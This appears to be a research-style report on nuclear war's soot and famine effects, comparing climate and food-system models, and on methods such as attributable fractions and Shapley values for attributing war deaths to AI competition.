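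The committee described four possible wars, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, for other researchers to model. It ran no simulations itself and, as the National Academies state, did not connect any of the four to an outcome. Its task did not include predicting those outcomes or the effects of fallout.

Scientists understand the climate fairly well, but they know much less about how modern cities burn and how people would behave during and after a nuclear war. The soot formula multiplies five factors, so if each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction. The National Academies concluded that gaps in data and tested models prevent precise estimates for any given war.

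Even so, the committee criticized several common assumptions. Many climate studies assume that every explosion starts a mass fire, which the committee called unlikely. Some older studies assumed that countries would use tens of thousands of warheads, far more than exist today, or fire everything they had. The committee thought it more realistic to assume that a country would use about half its arsenal and keep the rest to deter others. At the study's launch, the committee urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

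These criticisms mostly suggest less soot than in the best-known scenarios, but they are no reason to assume there would be none. The committee mainly recommended that several groups run different models with the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming. That would show which disagreements come from the models and which from the assumptions about fuel.

### The discussion in 2026

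The next major assessment is due in 2027 from an independent panel of 21 scientific experts, which the UN General Assembly created in December 2024. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a broader task than the National Academies had, including radiation as well as climate, farming and public health. The UN last published a study of this kind in 1988.

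Jehn wrote a submission to the panel with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that studies how to prevent famine after a catastrophe. In the submission, which became public in February 2026, Jehn calls how well modern cities would burn a major unresolved question. Existing estimates of nuclear winter range from impossible to guaranteed. Jehn also asks other groups to repeat the climate simulations with different models, since nobody has organized the kind of comparison the National Academies recommended.

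Scientists, lawyers and policymakers discussed the subject in Stockholm on June 12, 2026. Pugwash, a network of scientists who work to reduce nuclear danger, was one of the organizers. Its summary, *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), describes cooling beyond that of the last Ice Age in some scenarios with a lot of soot. One speaker warned that ports could freeze in places that don't usually have long frosts. Participants also complained that research on nuclear winter gets little money relative to the size of the risk. The summary focuses on the effects of large amounts of soot and doesn't discuss whether cities hold enough fuel to produce that much, so it does little to settle the dispute.

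### Soot from attacks on silos and on cities

An attack on remote missile silos would probably produce very little soot. Suppose strikes on all 450 American silos each burned 100 square kilometers of grassland (an illustrative figure). Grassland holds about half a kilogram of fuel per square meter, and burning vegetation gives off about half a gram of soot per kilogram, so the fires would produce about 0.01 Tg before rain removed any of it. The same area of temperate forest would produce less than 0.2 Tg. Explosions at ground level would also throw up dust, and the larger warheads could lift some of it into the stratosphere, but the National Academies expect this amount to be small compared with the smoke from large fires.

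A real counterforce war would produce more soot, because some military targets are in or near cities. The amount would depend mainly on how many of those targets each side attacked. The area that heat can ignite grows roughly in proportion to a warhead's yield, so a 100-kiloton warhead might burn about 80 square kilometers. If 100 such warheads started city fires, the formula gives about 0.2 Tg of soot with 20 kilograms of fuel per square meter and the other factors as in the first example. It gives about 5 Tg with 40 kilograms of fuel per square meter, all of it burned, 20 grams of soot per kilogram burned, and 80% of the soot lifted into the upper atmosphere.

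A war on cities with 1,000 such warheads would produce ten times as much.

| Type of war | Soot that stays up |
|---|---|
| Attacks on remote silos only | Under 0.2 Tg |
| Attacks on nuclear forces, with 100 warheads starting city fires | 0.2 to 5 Tg |
| 1,000 warheads on cities | 2 to 50 Tg |

The last two ranges are rough, and the true amount could fall outside them. If the fires in the war on cities produced soot at the lower rate but lifted only 1% of it, less than 0.1 Tg would stay in the upper atmosphere. Researchers at Los Alamos would consider this plausible for cities with little fuel. The high end requires nearly every warhead to start an intense fire in a district with plenty to burn, which becomes less likely as the attacker runs out of crowded districts.

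The 150 Tg scenario is even more extreme. Its 4,400 fires, at 80 square kilometers each, would cover about 350,000 square kilometers. In the 1980s, SCOPE estimated that the cities and suburbs of Europe, North America and the Soviet Union together covered a few hundred thousand square kilometers. All nuclear-armed states together now have about 4,000 deployed warheads, and they would aim many of them at military targets outside cities. 150 Tg is not impossible, because many of those warheads are more powerful than 100 kilotons, but it is better treated as a worst case than as the expected result of a war between the United States and Russia. That much soot is even less likely in a war between the United States and China, because China has far fewer warheads than Russia.

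## How many people would starve

Most of the people killed by soot would die of hunger. The best-known estimate comes from Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, who in 2022 modeled how six amounts of soot would affect the climate, harvests and each country's food supply. According to Rutgers University, where Xia and Robock work, the study found that more than 5 billion people would starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion. Both figures assume that the wars produce the disputed amounts of soot and that countries stop trading food.

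### From soot to the number of people fed

Xia and colleagues first used a climate model to simulate the years after the soot entered the upper atmosphere in mid-May. Average temperatures over the world's farmland fell by up to 1.5°C with 5 Tg of soot and by up to 14.8°C with 150 Tg.

Xia and colleagues then fed the simulated sunlight, temperature and rainfall into a crop model covering maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. With 5 Tg of soot, calories from these crops fell by an average of 7% over the first five years, which would be the largest shortfall since records began in 1961. The loss reached as much as 50% with 47 Tg and about 90% with 150 Tg. The team applied the average loss to all other crops and assumed that meat, milk and eggs would decline in proportion to animal feed. Ocean fishing declined less, but wild fish provide too few calories to make up the difference.

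The next step is to calculate how much food each country would have without trade. A country that grows 40% of the wheat it uses would have 40% of its usual wheat supply, before any loss from the cold, while one that grows twice what it uses would keep the surplus.

Finally, Xia and colleagues counted how many people each country could feed. They took 1,911 kilocalories (kcal) a day as enough to keep an underweight person alive and working, and assumed that each country would give that amount to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest:

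share of people fed = food available per person × (1 − share wasted at home) ÷ 1,911

In 2010, the base year, the world's average food supply was 2,855 kcal per person per day, and households wasted about 20% of it. If a country with that supply lost half of it and still wasted 20% of the rest, people could eat an average of 1,142 kcal a day. That would feed 60% of them at the required level, and the other 40% would count as starving.

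| Soot | Warheads used on cities | World food supply in the second year, compared with 2010 | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | −77% | 5.3 billion |

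The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is the attack on cities in seven countries. The food supply rises in the first row because people eat half of the grain that would normally feed animals. The widely quoted figure of 2 billion deaths comes from the two largest India–Pakistan wars, not from the war with 100 small bombs that Los Alamos studied.

The countries in the data had 6.7 billion people in 2010, so 2.5 billion is 37% of them and 5.3 billion is 80%. The same shares of today's population would be about 3.1 and 6.6 billion, although harvests have also grown since 2010.

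Most of the famine caused by an India–Pakistan war would occur far from the fighting. With 47 Tg of soot, the food supply falls by 18% in India, 79% in the United States and more than 80% in China, because farms farther from the equator have less warmth to lose. China could then feed only about a quarter of its people, so roughly 1 billion of the 2.5 billion deaths would be there.

Xia and colleagues did not subtract the people the explosions would kill from their starvation estimates. In the 150 Tg scenario, most of the 360 million direct deaths occur in countries that lose nearly all their food, so adding them to the 5.3 billion starvation deaths would count most of these people twice.

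### What the totals assume

The end of trade matters most when there is little soot. Even with normal harvests and no war, countries that stopped trading food could feed only 94.8% of the 2010 population, leaving about 350 million people without food. The number is lower, 255 million, in the scenario with 5 Tg of soot, because people eat some of the animal feed. Eating that feed saves more people than the soot kills, so the deaths in that scenario come from the loss of trade.

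In the study's variants where countries divide all food equally, everyone could stay active with 5 Tg of soot, even without changing what animals eat. Cutting household waste from 20% to 10% would be enough with 16 Tg, and ending it would let everyone survive with 27 Tg. With 47 Tg, the world could feed everyone if people also ate all the grain now fed to animals. With the same harvests, the death toll for 47 Tg therefore ranges from zero to 2.5 billion, depending on how people share and use food.

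Without trade, these savings help less. If people ate all the grain fed to animals and wasted nothing, the number without food would fall from 926 million to about 400 million with 16 Tg, and from 1.4 billion to just under 1 billion with 27 Tg. With 150 Tg, ending household waste only reduces the number from 5.3 to 5.1 billion, because there is so little food left to save.

Xia and colleagues also assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year. The world's stores would last about nine months at normal rates of consumption. Strict rationing could stretch them into a second year, but the cold would last much longer.

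The rule for sharing food within a country can make the toll too high or too low. In a mild shortage, equal portions of 1,800 kcal a day would leave everyone thin but could keep most people alive, while the rule gives a death toll of 6%. In a severe shortage, equal portions could kill everyone. An average adult loses weight quickly on less than about 1,150 kcal a day, even at rest. In the example above, only 1,142 kcal is available per person, so feeding 60% of people properly would save far more lives than sharing equally. No government is likely to carry out either kind of sharing exactly.

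The model assumes that farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places and that nobody develops new sources of food, both of which raise the estimated toll. But it leaves out killing frosts, damage from ultraviolet light, and shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which would reduce harvests further.

Later crop models give similar losses for the same amounts of soot. In *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025) found that in the worst year, calorie production would fall by 23% with 16 Tg of soot, 53% with 47 Tg and 85% with 150 Tg. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* covers only maize but accounts for ultraviolet light and for farmers switching to faster-growing varieties. The maize losses range from 7% with 5 Tg to 80% with 150 Tg.

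Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) were the first to test such models against real plants in nuclear-winter conditions. For *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, they grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers that imitated the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. In the tropical chamber, wheat yielded about 60% of the global average, and canola and potatoes did roughly as well as normal, though each result came from a single pot. In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers could still harvest the grain by hand, but machines would lose much of it. Existing models don't include this problem, so they may overestimate wheat harvests in places like Europe and the northern United States.

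### How much adaptation could save

Much of the research on feeding people after a nuclear war comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). Its most complete estimate is in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024). They took the harvests Xia and colleagues had calculated for 150 Tg and looked for the best way to use the remaining food each month for ten years. The table gives the share of people who could eat 2,100 kcal a day in the worst month. Each row adds a measure to those above it.

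| Response | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | not given |
| Less waste, and less grain for animals and fuel | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stored food | 37% | not given |
| People get enough before animals or fuel plants get any | 51% | 69% |
| New food sources | 68% | 109% |

In a world of 7.8 billion people, as in 2020, 6.6 billion would be without food if there were no response. Taking every measure except trade would reduce that number to 2.5 billion. If trade also continued, there would be enough food for everyone.

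Without trade, the largest reductions in starvation would come from using existing food differently, such as feeding people crops that now go to animals and biofuels. Rivers and colleagues expect high prices to cause some of this shift without a government plan, since farmers could earn more by selling maize for people to eat than by feeding it to cattle. They assume the shift takes six months for biofuels and a year for animal feed. High prices might not redirect all the grain in time, so giving people priority would probably require laws prepared in advance.

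The new food sources are crops better suited to the cold, greenhouses, seaweed, sugar made from wood and other plant fiber, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Without trade, each adds only 2 to 6 percentage points, and together they add 17. That total falls to 11 if countries don't ration their stored food, because many people would starve before the new supplies arrived.

Moving crops looks like the simplest of these measures, since it uses land that people already farm. Blouin and colleagues calculate that planting the best crop in each place could roughly double food production in the worst years of a 150 Tg winter. That would raise production from 15% of normal to about 30%, which could save billions of people but would still leave a widespread famine. Mild cooling favors planting more rice and maize, while severe cooling favors hardy crops such as rapeseed. Farmers would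 need seed for crops they had never grown, and PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable* describes a proposal from Penn State researchers to stockpile kits of fast-growing, cold-adapted varieties.

Seaweed could grow in tropical oceans even after a large nuclear war. Jehn, Dingal and colleagues (2024), in *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, found that farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months. A colder climate would help seaweed grow by strengthening the ocean mixing that brings up nutrients. But people can't live mainly on seaweed, because it is hard to digest and contains a lot of iodine. Rivers and colleagues limit it to 10% of what people eat, and the rest of the harvest could go to animals or fuel.

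Rivers and colleagues assume that 190 million hectares of simple plastic greenhouses would be built, an area larger than all the cropland in the United States. Seaweed farms would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, about 300 times the output in 2016. The world makes enough plastic for the rope but has far too few machines to twist it. Rivers and colleagues think spending $30 million to $300 million on research and pilot plants before a war would make this kind of expansion feasible.

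### Whether governments could carry it out

A government that had just lost its capital and its power grid might be unable to ration bread, let alone build seaweed farms. Rivers and colleagues accept much of this objection and call their analysis a best case. Their model leaves out destroyed infrastructure, continued fighting, mass migration and the collapse of banks. Some people would also starve before any plan could help. In Nigeria, for example, food would run short within six months without trade, because stocks are small and the harvest comes late in the year.

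Some evidence suggests that governments can change a food system quickly. During World War II, British farmers switched from raising animals to growing staple crops, and rationing gave many poor people a better diet than before the war. However, Britain still had a working government and food from overseas. Countries not hit by warheads would be in a similar position at first, but they might depend on the warring countries for equipment. China is the world's largest producer of plastics, which the greenhouses and rope would require, so a war between the United States and China could remove a main supplier.

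*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers an even harsher case, in which the United States has no crops, fish or foreign trade and has to make food in factories. It focuses on the United States partly because the country's large food reserves would allow time to build the factories. Most countries have neither the reserves nor the industry to do this. According to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025), a review of the possible foods, the worst disasters would require "monumental adaptation efforts."

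Trade is the most doubtful part of the plan. Governments banned food exports during the rice crisis of 2007–08, the COVID-19 pandemic and the first months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when shortages were tiny compared with those a great-power war could cause. One ban raises prices elsewhere, which gives other governments a reason to impose their own.

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, calculated that most countries would lose between 50% and 100% of their imports of staple grains and soybeans after a 37 Tg war, mainly because the biggest exporters would have poor harvests. This estimate may be too optimistic. The model cuts exports in proportion to harvests, so a country whose harvest falls by 30% exports 30% less. Governments would probably feed their own people first and cut exports by more.

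Some people would die of hunger even if the world had enough food for everyone. Rivers and colleagues estimate that the world now has 116% of the calories it needs, yet between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020. In their best case for a nuclear winter, the supply falls to 109%, prices rise, and many more people cannot afford food.

The objection is strongest at 150 Tg, where survival depends on industries that barely exist. At 16 or 27 Tg, people could make much of the adjustment by eating animal feed and wasting less food, which they would have good reason to do anyway. Countries that depend on food imports would still be in danger, but some trade would probably continue, since Argentina and Australia could have food to sell. The death toll at these levels could therefore be well below Xia and colleagues' figures. Preventing every death from starvation would take more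 cooperation than governments have shown in much smaller crises.

### Why other estimates differ

Rodriguez's famine estimate for a war between the United States and Russia starts from much less soot, because most of the warheads in that model hit military targets. When Rethink Priorities revised its estimate of direct deaths in December 2019, it also raised the average amount of soot from 20 to 30 Tg, with a 90% interval of 14 to 66 Tg. The increase came partly from counting fires caused by attacks on military targets near cities. The chance of more than 50 Tg, which Rodriguez treats as the threshold for a severe nuclear winter, rose from just under 1% to about 11%.

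Rodriguez expects 5.5 billion famine deaths, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 7.5 billion. That is about 70% of the population at the time, far more than Xia and colleagues later found for similar amounts of soot. Their results imply that about 24% of people, or 2 billion today, would lack food at 30 Tg of soot. Without such a model, Rodriguez drew an S-shaped curve through the few existing estimates. One of them, 2 billion deaths from a small war, included everyone who was already short of food and more than a billion people in China who might become so. Rodriguez called this part of the work extremely speculative, and the newer model is a better guide.

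Critics have reached lower tolls mainly by estimating less soot. Bean (2022), in *Nuclear Winter*, argues that Toon and colleagues made several assumptions that each exaggerate the amount. Bean's six corrections, multiplied together, reduce the soot by a factor of about 191, from 180 Tg in one version of the 4,400-warhead scenario to 0.9 Tg. The Earth would then cool by about 0.2°C, too little to cause a large famine by itself. But because the corrections are multiplied, the factor would shrink quickly if a few of them were too large.

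*A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* combines results from both sides of the soot dispute and accounts for attacks on military targets. It finds that 20% of large nuclear wars would cool the land by at least 1°C and 1% would cool it by at least 4°C. On this view, the explosions could well kill more people than the cooling, though nuclear winter would remain one of the main threats to the world's food supply.

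In 2023 a contractor for ALLFED, writing in a personal capacity, gave equal weight to results derived from work at Los Alamos and by Toon's group. For wars with more than about 1,070 nuclear explosions, a fifth of them aimed at cities, the calculation gives an average of 22 Tg of soot and 392 million famine deaths. The toll would be about 47 million using only the Los Alamos result and about 3.2 billion using only the Toon group's.

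That calculation also assumes that trade continues, people eat all the grain grown for animals and nobody wastes food, so famine begins only above about 11 Tg of soot. At 22 Tg, 4.4% of people starve. Xia and colleagues' main results would give about 18%, four times as many, for the same amount of soot.

| Estimate | Soot | Famine deaths | Treatment of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, US–Russia war | 150 Tg | 5.3 billion | No trade, half of animal grain goes to people |
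| Rodriguez | 30 Tg | 5.5 billion | Curve through earlier estimates |
| ALLFED contractor, both views of soot | 22 Tg | 392 million | Trade continues, all animal grain goes to people |
| Bean | 0.9 Tg | not given | No food model |

The lower rows of Xia and colleagues' table are the least likely to apply to a war between the United States and China. If the two sides attacked mainly nuclear forces and produced at most 5 Tg of soot, the number of famine deaths would depend more on whether trade continued than on the weather. If they used 1,000 warheads on cities and the fires produced close to 50 Tg, billions of people would be at risk of starvation.

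### Deaths without a nuclear winter

People could starve even if the soot never reached the upper atmosphere. The closest published estimates are of the share of people whom countries could not feed if harvests were normal but food trade stopped. Xia and colleagues estimate about 5%. Rivers and colleagues estimate 6%, even with rationing and less grain for animals. That is roughly 430 to 500 million people today. These estimates assume a complete and lasting end to food trade, which is much worse than a US–China war would probably cause. For example, ships could still carry grain from Brazil to Egypt if they could get fuel and insurance.

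Farms also need industrial supplies. Nuclear explosions high above the Earth can produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages power grids over a wide area, and without electricity, factories stop making fertilizer, pesticides and fuel. If this happened worldwide, food production could fall by as much as 70% once stocks ran out. Jehn and colleagues calculate that most countries would then lose 25% to 50% of their grain and soybean imports. The typical loss of wheat would be similar to that in a 37 Tg winter but spread more evenly, so fewer exporters would fail completely. Jehn and colleagues did not estimate how many deaths these losses would cause. A war in which only a few countries lost their industry would do less damage, but how much less is unclear.

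Some long-term effects are small by comparison. Soot would damage the ozone layer, which would then let through more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) puts the resulting deaths at more than 75,000 in some cases.

Deaths from the loss of medicine, electricity and clean water are much harder to estimate, and there is no reliable worldwide figure. Researchers have studied parts of the problem, such as New Zealand's supply of medicines without trade and the freezing of water pipes in a nuclear winter. People who need insulin or dialysis would be among the first to die, followed by many with infections that hospitals normally treat. The toll would depend on how much of the power grid survived and how soon help arrived.

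Leaving out deaths from the breakdown of services could distort the total for a limited nuclear war. The United States and China have about 1.75 billion people between them. If the breakdown killed 1% of them (an invented figure), about 17 million would die, which is within the range of 8 to 24 million direct deaths in the limited exchange between the two countries.

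## What share of the deaths to attribute to AI

A reasonable way to estimate AI's share of the deaths is to compare the expected deaths with those expected in the same world without the AI development in question. Attributing every death to AI would overstate its part, because the United States and the Soviet Union could have fought a nuclear war long before modern AI existed, and great powers could still fight one over a border or an alliance. But some wars might not happen without the competition over AI, and the deaths in those wars should count toward its share even though governments gave the orders.

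### Which world to compare with

The counterfactual world has the same governments, arsenals and territorial disputes as the real one, but it lacks both the AI development and its effects. Without a race for AI, for example, the United States would have had less reason to restrict chip sales to China, and Taiwan's chip factories would matter less to both countries. An estimate that removed the race but kept these effects could understate AI's share of the deaths.

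The share also depends on which development one assumes does not happen. Suppose the chance of a great-power war over some period is 10%. This number and the others in the table are invented.

| The same world without | Chance of war | Share of the 10% attributable to what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Any advanced AI | 8% | 20% |
| A race between states to lead in AI | 7% | 30% |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 9% | 10% |

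In this example, removing the race reduces the risk by more than removing AI altogether. That could happen if AI also does some good, such as improving warning systems and tools for checking that states keep their agreements, because a world with AI but no race would keep those benefits. The three shares can't be added together because removing advanced AI also removes the race for it and its use in nuclear command.

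The natural comparison is a world without an AI race, but no large survey has asked forecasters about it. Experts expected an agreement on AI in nuclear command to cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, but such an agreement is a much narrower change than the absence of a race. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey compared slow AI progress with fast progress, rather than cooperation with rivalry.

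### More wars and deadlier wars

AI could add to the expected toll by making war more likely, by making it deadlier, or both. Let p be the probability of a great-power war and D the average number of deaths if it happens, with a subscript 1 for the world with the AI development and 0 for the world without it. The deaths attributable to AI are the difference between p₁D₁ and p₀D₀. Adding and subtracting p₁D₀ splits that difference in two:

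p₁D₁ − p₀D₀ = (p₁ − p₀)D₀ + p₁(D₁ − D₀)

The term (p₁ − p₀)D₀ measures the effect of more frequent war, and p₁(D₁ − D₀) measures the effect of deadlier war.

Suppose again that AI raises the chance of war from 8% to 10%, but that it also raises the chance of a war turning nuclear from 10% to 12%. The average death toll of a war would then rise from about 50 million to about 60 million, and expected deaths would rise from 4 million to 6 million. More frequent war accounts for 1 million of the increase (2% of 50 million), and deadlier war for the other 1 million (10% of the additional 10 million).

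The split between deadlier war and more frequent war is slightly arbitrary, because the additional wars are also deadlier. The formula assigns the resulting 200,000 expected deaths (2% of 10 million) to deadlier war, but assigning them to more frequent war would be equally valid and wouldn't change the total.

In this example, AI accounts for 2 million of the 6 million expected deaths, or 33%. If AI changed only the probability of war, D would cancel out, and the share would depend only on the relative risk, RR = p₁/p₀:

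attributable fraction = (RR − 1)/RR

| Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |

AI would have to double the risk of war to account for half of the resulting risk. This follows from the formula epidemiologists use to estimate how many cases of lung cancer are due to smoking.

An attributable fraction of 20% means that if history could run many times, 20 of every 100 great-power wars would not have happened without AI. It does not mean that AI causes a fifth of every war. Historians might be able to tell whether a particular war was one of the 20, if enough records survived, but nobody can tell in advance.

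The simple formula can be badly wrong when AI also affects D. In the example, it gives 20% instead of 33%, even though the chance of nuclear escalation rose by only two percentage points. The evidence that AI changes the toll of conventional fighting is weak, so its effect on nuclear use matters most here, and that effect is one of the hardest to measure.

### A forecast with and without superintelligence

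In October 2024 Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance that various catastrophes would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Seven members took part, though most questions had fewer answers. The summary table gives 23% for war, 12% for a world war and 10% for AI. (The notes on each question give slightly higher averages for war and world war, 25% and 15%.)

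An event counted in every category it fit. For example, if AI invented a biological weapon and a country used it in a world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The 10% for AI may therefore overlap with the 23% for war, and dividing one by the other does not give AI's share of war deaths. Every world war is also a war, so the chance of an event in at least one of the three categories of war, world war and AI is between 23% and 33%, not the 45% obtained by adding their figures.

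The forecasters were unsure how to apply the rule. One wrote that superintelligence was the main reason war was likely, but that it was unclear whether AI-caused wars belonged in the AI category. Another assumed that AI-powered wars did count and put the chance of a million deaths from AI at about 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it did not. Estimates for AI ranged from 1% to 40%. Part of that spread may come from different readings of the category rather than different views of the danger.

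One forecaster gave the numbers needed to calculate a share. They put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40%. They thought a war of this size had about a 60% chance of happening if superintelligence arrived, because it would be destabilizing, and about a 25% chance if it did not. The overall chance of war is then

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% = 24% + 15% = 39%.

If superintelligence were impossible, the chance would be 25%. Superintelligence therefore accounts for 14 of the 39 percentage points, or 36% of the risk. If it arrives, the relative risk is 60 ÷ 25, or 2.4, and the attributable fraction is 58%. The overall share of 36% is lower because the forecaster thought superintelligence would probably not arrive within ten years.

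The result varies greatly with the inputs. The first row of the table uses the forecaster's numbers, and every row assumes a 25% chance of war without superintelligence.

| Chance of superintelligence | Chance of war if it arrives | Overall chance of war | Share due to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 39% | 36% |
| 20% | 60% | 32% | 22% |
| 60% | 60% | 46% | 46% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 19% |
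| 40% | 30% | 27% | 7% |

The 36% is one forecaster's guess about all large wars, including civil wars, and the forecaster said they were unsure of the 25%. They also warned that an AI takeover might be hard to classify, so the 60% could include events that are not wars between governments. The 25% could also include wars caused by a race for superintelligence that didn't produce it, such as a war that began with a strike that stopped a rival's project. The share due to rivalry over AI could therefore be higher or lower than 36%.

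Another forecaster in the survey estimated the risk of war at 21.5%, based on how often wars this deadly happened between 1400 and 2000. The estimate leaves out AI and is close to the calculation's 25% baseline, so it gives that baseline a little support. It doesn't support the 60%, which can't be checked against any historical record.

### When a death counts as caused by AI

A share can be calculated in advance from probabilities alone, but deciding whether AI caused a war that has already happened requires a rule. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament needed one because its participants forecast catastrophes "due to AI." *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to write better forecasting questions, restates the tournament's rule that AI must be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. This covers events that would not have happened, or would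 have been extremely unlikely, without AI's substantial involvement in the year before.

The rule adapts the "but-for" test from law. According to CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an online law textbook, carelessness typically did not cause an injury that would have happened without it.

A false warning from an AI system is the easiest case to judge. If software reports incoming missiles that do not exist and a president launches in response, AI caused the war if the president would not have launched without the report. But an older warning system might have misread the same sensor data in the same way, and then the war would have happened without AI. If the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026 had led to war, attributing the deaths to AI would have depended on whether an analyst working without a chatbot would have made the same mistake.

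A preventive strike on data centers is harder to classify. If a state bombs its rival's data centers to stop it from building AGI, the attack would not have happened without the AI project, so it seems to meet the rule even though the attacker acted out of fear of the AI and not because of anything it did. The tournament used a similar rule for nuclear weapons, but did not count them as a proximate cause if they could have failed unexpectedly without making the catastrophe much less likely. Applying that test to AI could reverse the answer, because if the rival's system had secretly failed in training, the attacker would not have known and would have bombed the data centers anyway. For nuclear weapons, the tournament left cases on which reasonable people disagree to a panel of experts, and a preventive war over AI would probably need one too.

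A war over Taiwan would probably not meet the rule if chips were only part of the reason. Suppose the value of the chip factories raised the chance of war from 6% to 10%. A 6% chance is not "extremely unlikely," so none of the deaths would be attributed to AI, although the attributable fraction is 40%. The one-year limit could also exclude important causes. For example, China might decide to prepare an invasion because of export controls the United States had imposed several years earlier.

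An all-or-nothing rule makes sense for a forecasting tournament, because someone must eventually judge whether each event happened. But when used to estimate expected deaths, the rule ignores AI's contribution to wars that AI made moderately more likely. Forecasts of catastrophes "due to AI" therefore probably leave out some deaths that a calculation based on relative risk would include.

Even a clear rule for attributing deaths to AI needs evidence. McCaslin and colleagues drafted a forecasting question about AI in nuclear weapons systems that could resolve positively in several ways, including if a current or former official blamed a malfunction or launch on their country's AI. Governments might hide such a failure to protect their reputation, or invent one to excuse a deliberate attack.

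### Dividing deaths among several causes

Most wars have several causes, and the but-for shares of those causes can add up to more than 100%. Suppose the chance of war between the United States and China over some period is

- 1% with neither a competition over AI nor a dispute over Taiwan
- 2% with only the competition over AI
- 4% with only the dispute over Taiwan
- 10% with both.

Ending the competition over AI would reduce the risk of war from 10% to 4%, so the competition's but-for share is 60%. Settling the dispute over Taiwan would reduce the risk from 10% to 2%, a share of 80%. The shares add up to 140% because some of the wars need both causes, so removing either one would prevent them. An analyst who added the deaths attributed to each cause would therefore count many people twice.

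The Shapley value avoids the problem. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. A cause's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the risk when the causes are added one at a time, in every possible order.

| Cause | Increase if added first | Increase if added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition over AI | 1 point | 6 points | 3.5 points |
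| Dispute over Taiwan | 3 points | 8 points | 5.5 points |

These values add up to 9 percentage points, and the 1% risk that exists without either cause brings the total to 10%. Competition over AI now accounts for 35% of the risk instead of 60%.

But-for shares can also be too small. Suppose an AI system and a faulty radar both report a missile attack at the same moment, and either alone would have led to a launch. Removing only the AI would not have prevented the war, nor would fixing only the radar. The but-for test so assigns each a share of zero, while the Shapley value assigns each a share of one half.

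Courts face the same difficulty. CALI notes that cases with several causes may need a different test, and Weigand (2019) reports that American courts and litigants have increasingly asked whether something was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under that test, a court could hold both the AI and the radar responsible. But the test does not produce a percentage, so it can't be used to calculate expected deaths.

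But-for shares suit decisions about a single cause. In the Taiwan example, a government considering a treaty to end the competition over AI should expect the risk to fall by 6 points if the treaty works, so the Shapley value of 3.5 points would understate the benefit. Shapley values are useful when the shares have to add up to the total, as in a table that divides expected war deaths among AI, territorial disputes and everything else.

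The Shapley value has two practical drawbacks. Calculating it requires estimating the death toll under every combination of causes, including some very unlike our own world, such as an intense AI race with no dispute over Taiwan. The result also depends on how the causes are divided. If a war requires both the competition over AI and the dispute over Taiwan, each gets half the deaths. If the dispute is then split into China's claim to the island and American support for Taiwan, and the war requires both of those too, each of the three causes gets a third, so AI's share falls from 50% to 33% even though the war is the same.

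The attributable fraction is the share of expected deaths that would not occur without the competition over AI. It should not be added to similar shares for other causes.

### Counting the same war twice

A single war can be both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe, though lists of global risks usually separate the two. Under the tournament's rules, a nuclear war that killed more than 10% of humanity after a false AI warning would count as both. A summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute lists nuclear weapons among the ways participants thought AI could cause a catastrophe. One team argued that armed forces tend to be overconfident about new technology they don't fully understand, and that the danger of AI leading to nuclear war was growing as militaries used it in strategic planning.

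The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 and a 4% chance of a nuclear one. The chance of at least one is 6.13% if no catastrophe would count as both, 5.13% if a quarter of the nuclear risk also counts as AI risk, and 4% if the two overlap as much as possible. Specialists' forecasts allow a wider range. AI experts put the AI risk at 12% and nuclear experts put the nuclear risk at 8%, so the combined risk could be anywhere from 12% to 20%.

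Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the total risk from all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9.05% by 2100, while the medians for nuclear weapons, AI, disease and other natural disasters add up to about 8%. A sum below the total doesn't establish that there is little double counting, because the total also includes causes that forecasters weren't asked about separately, and medians from different questions need not add up.

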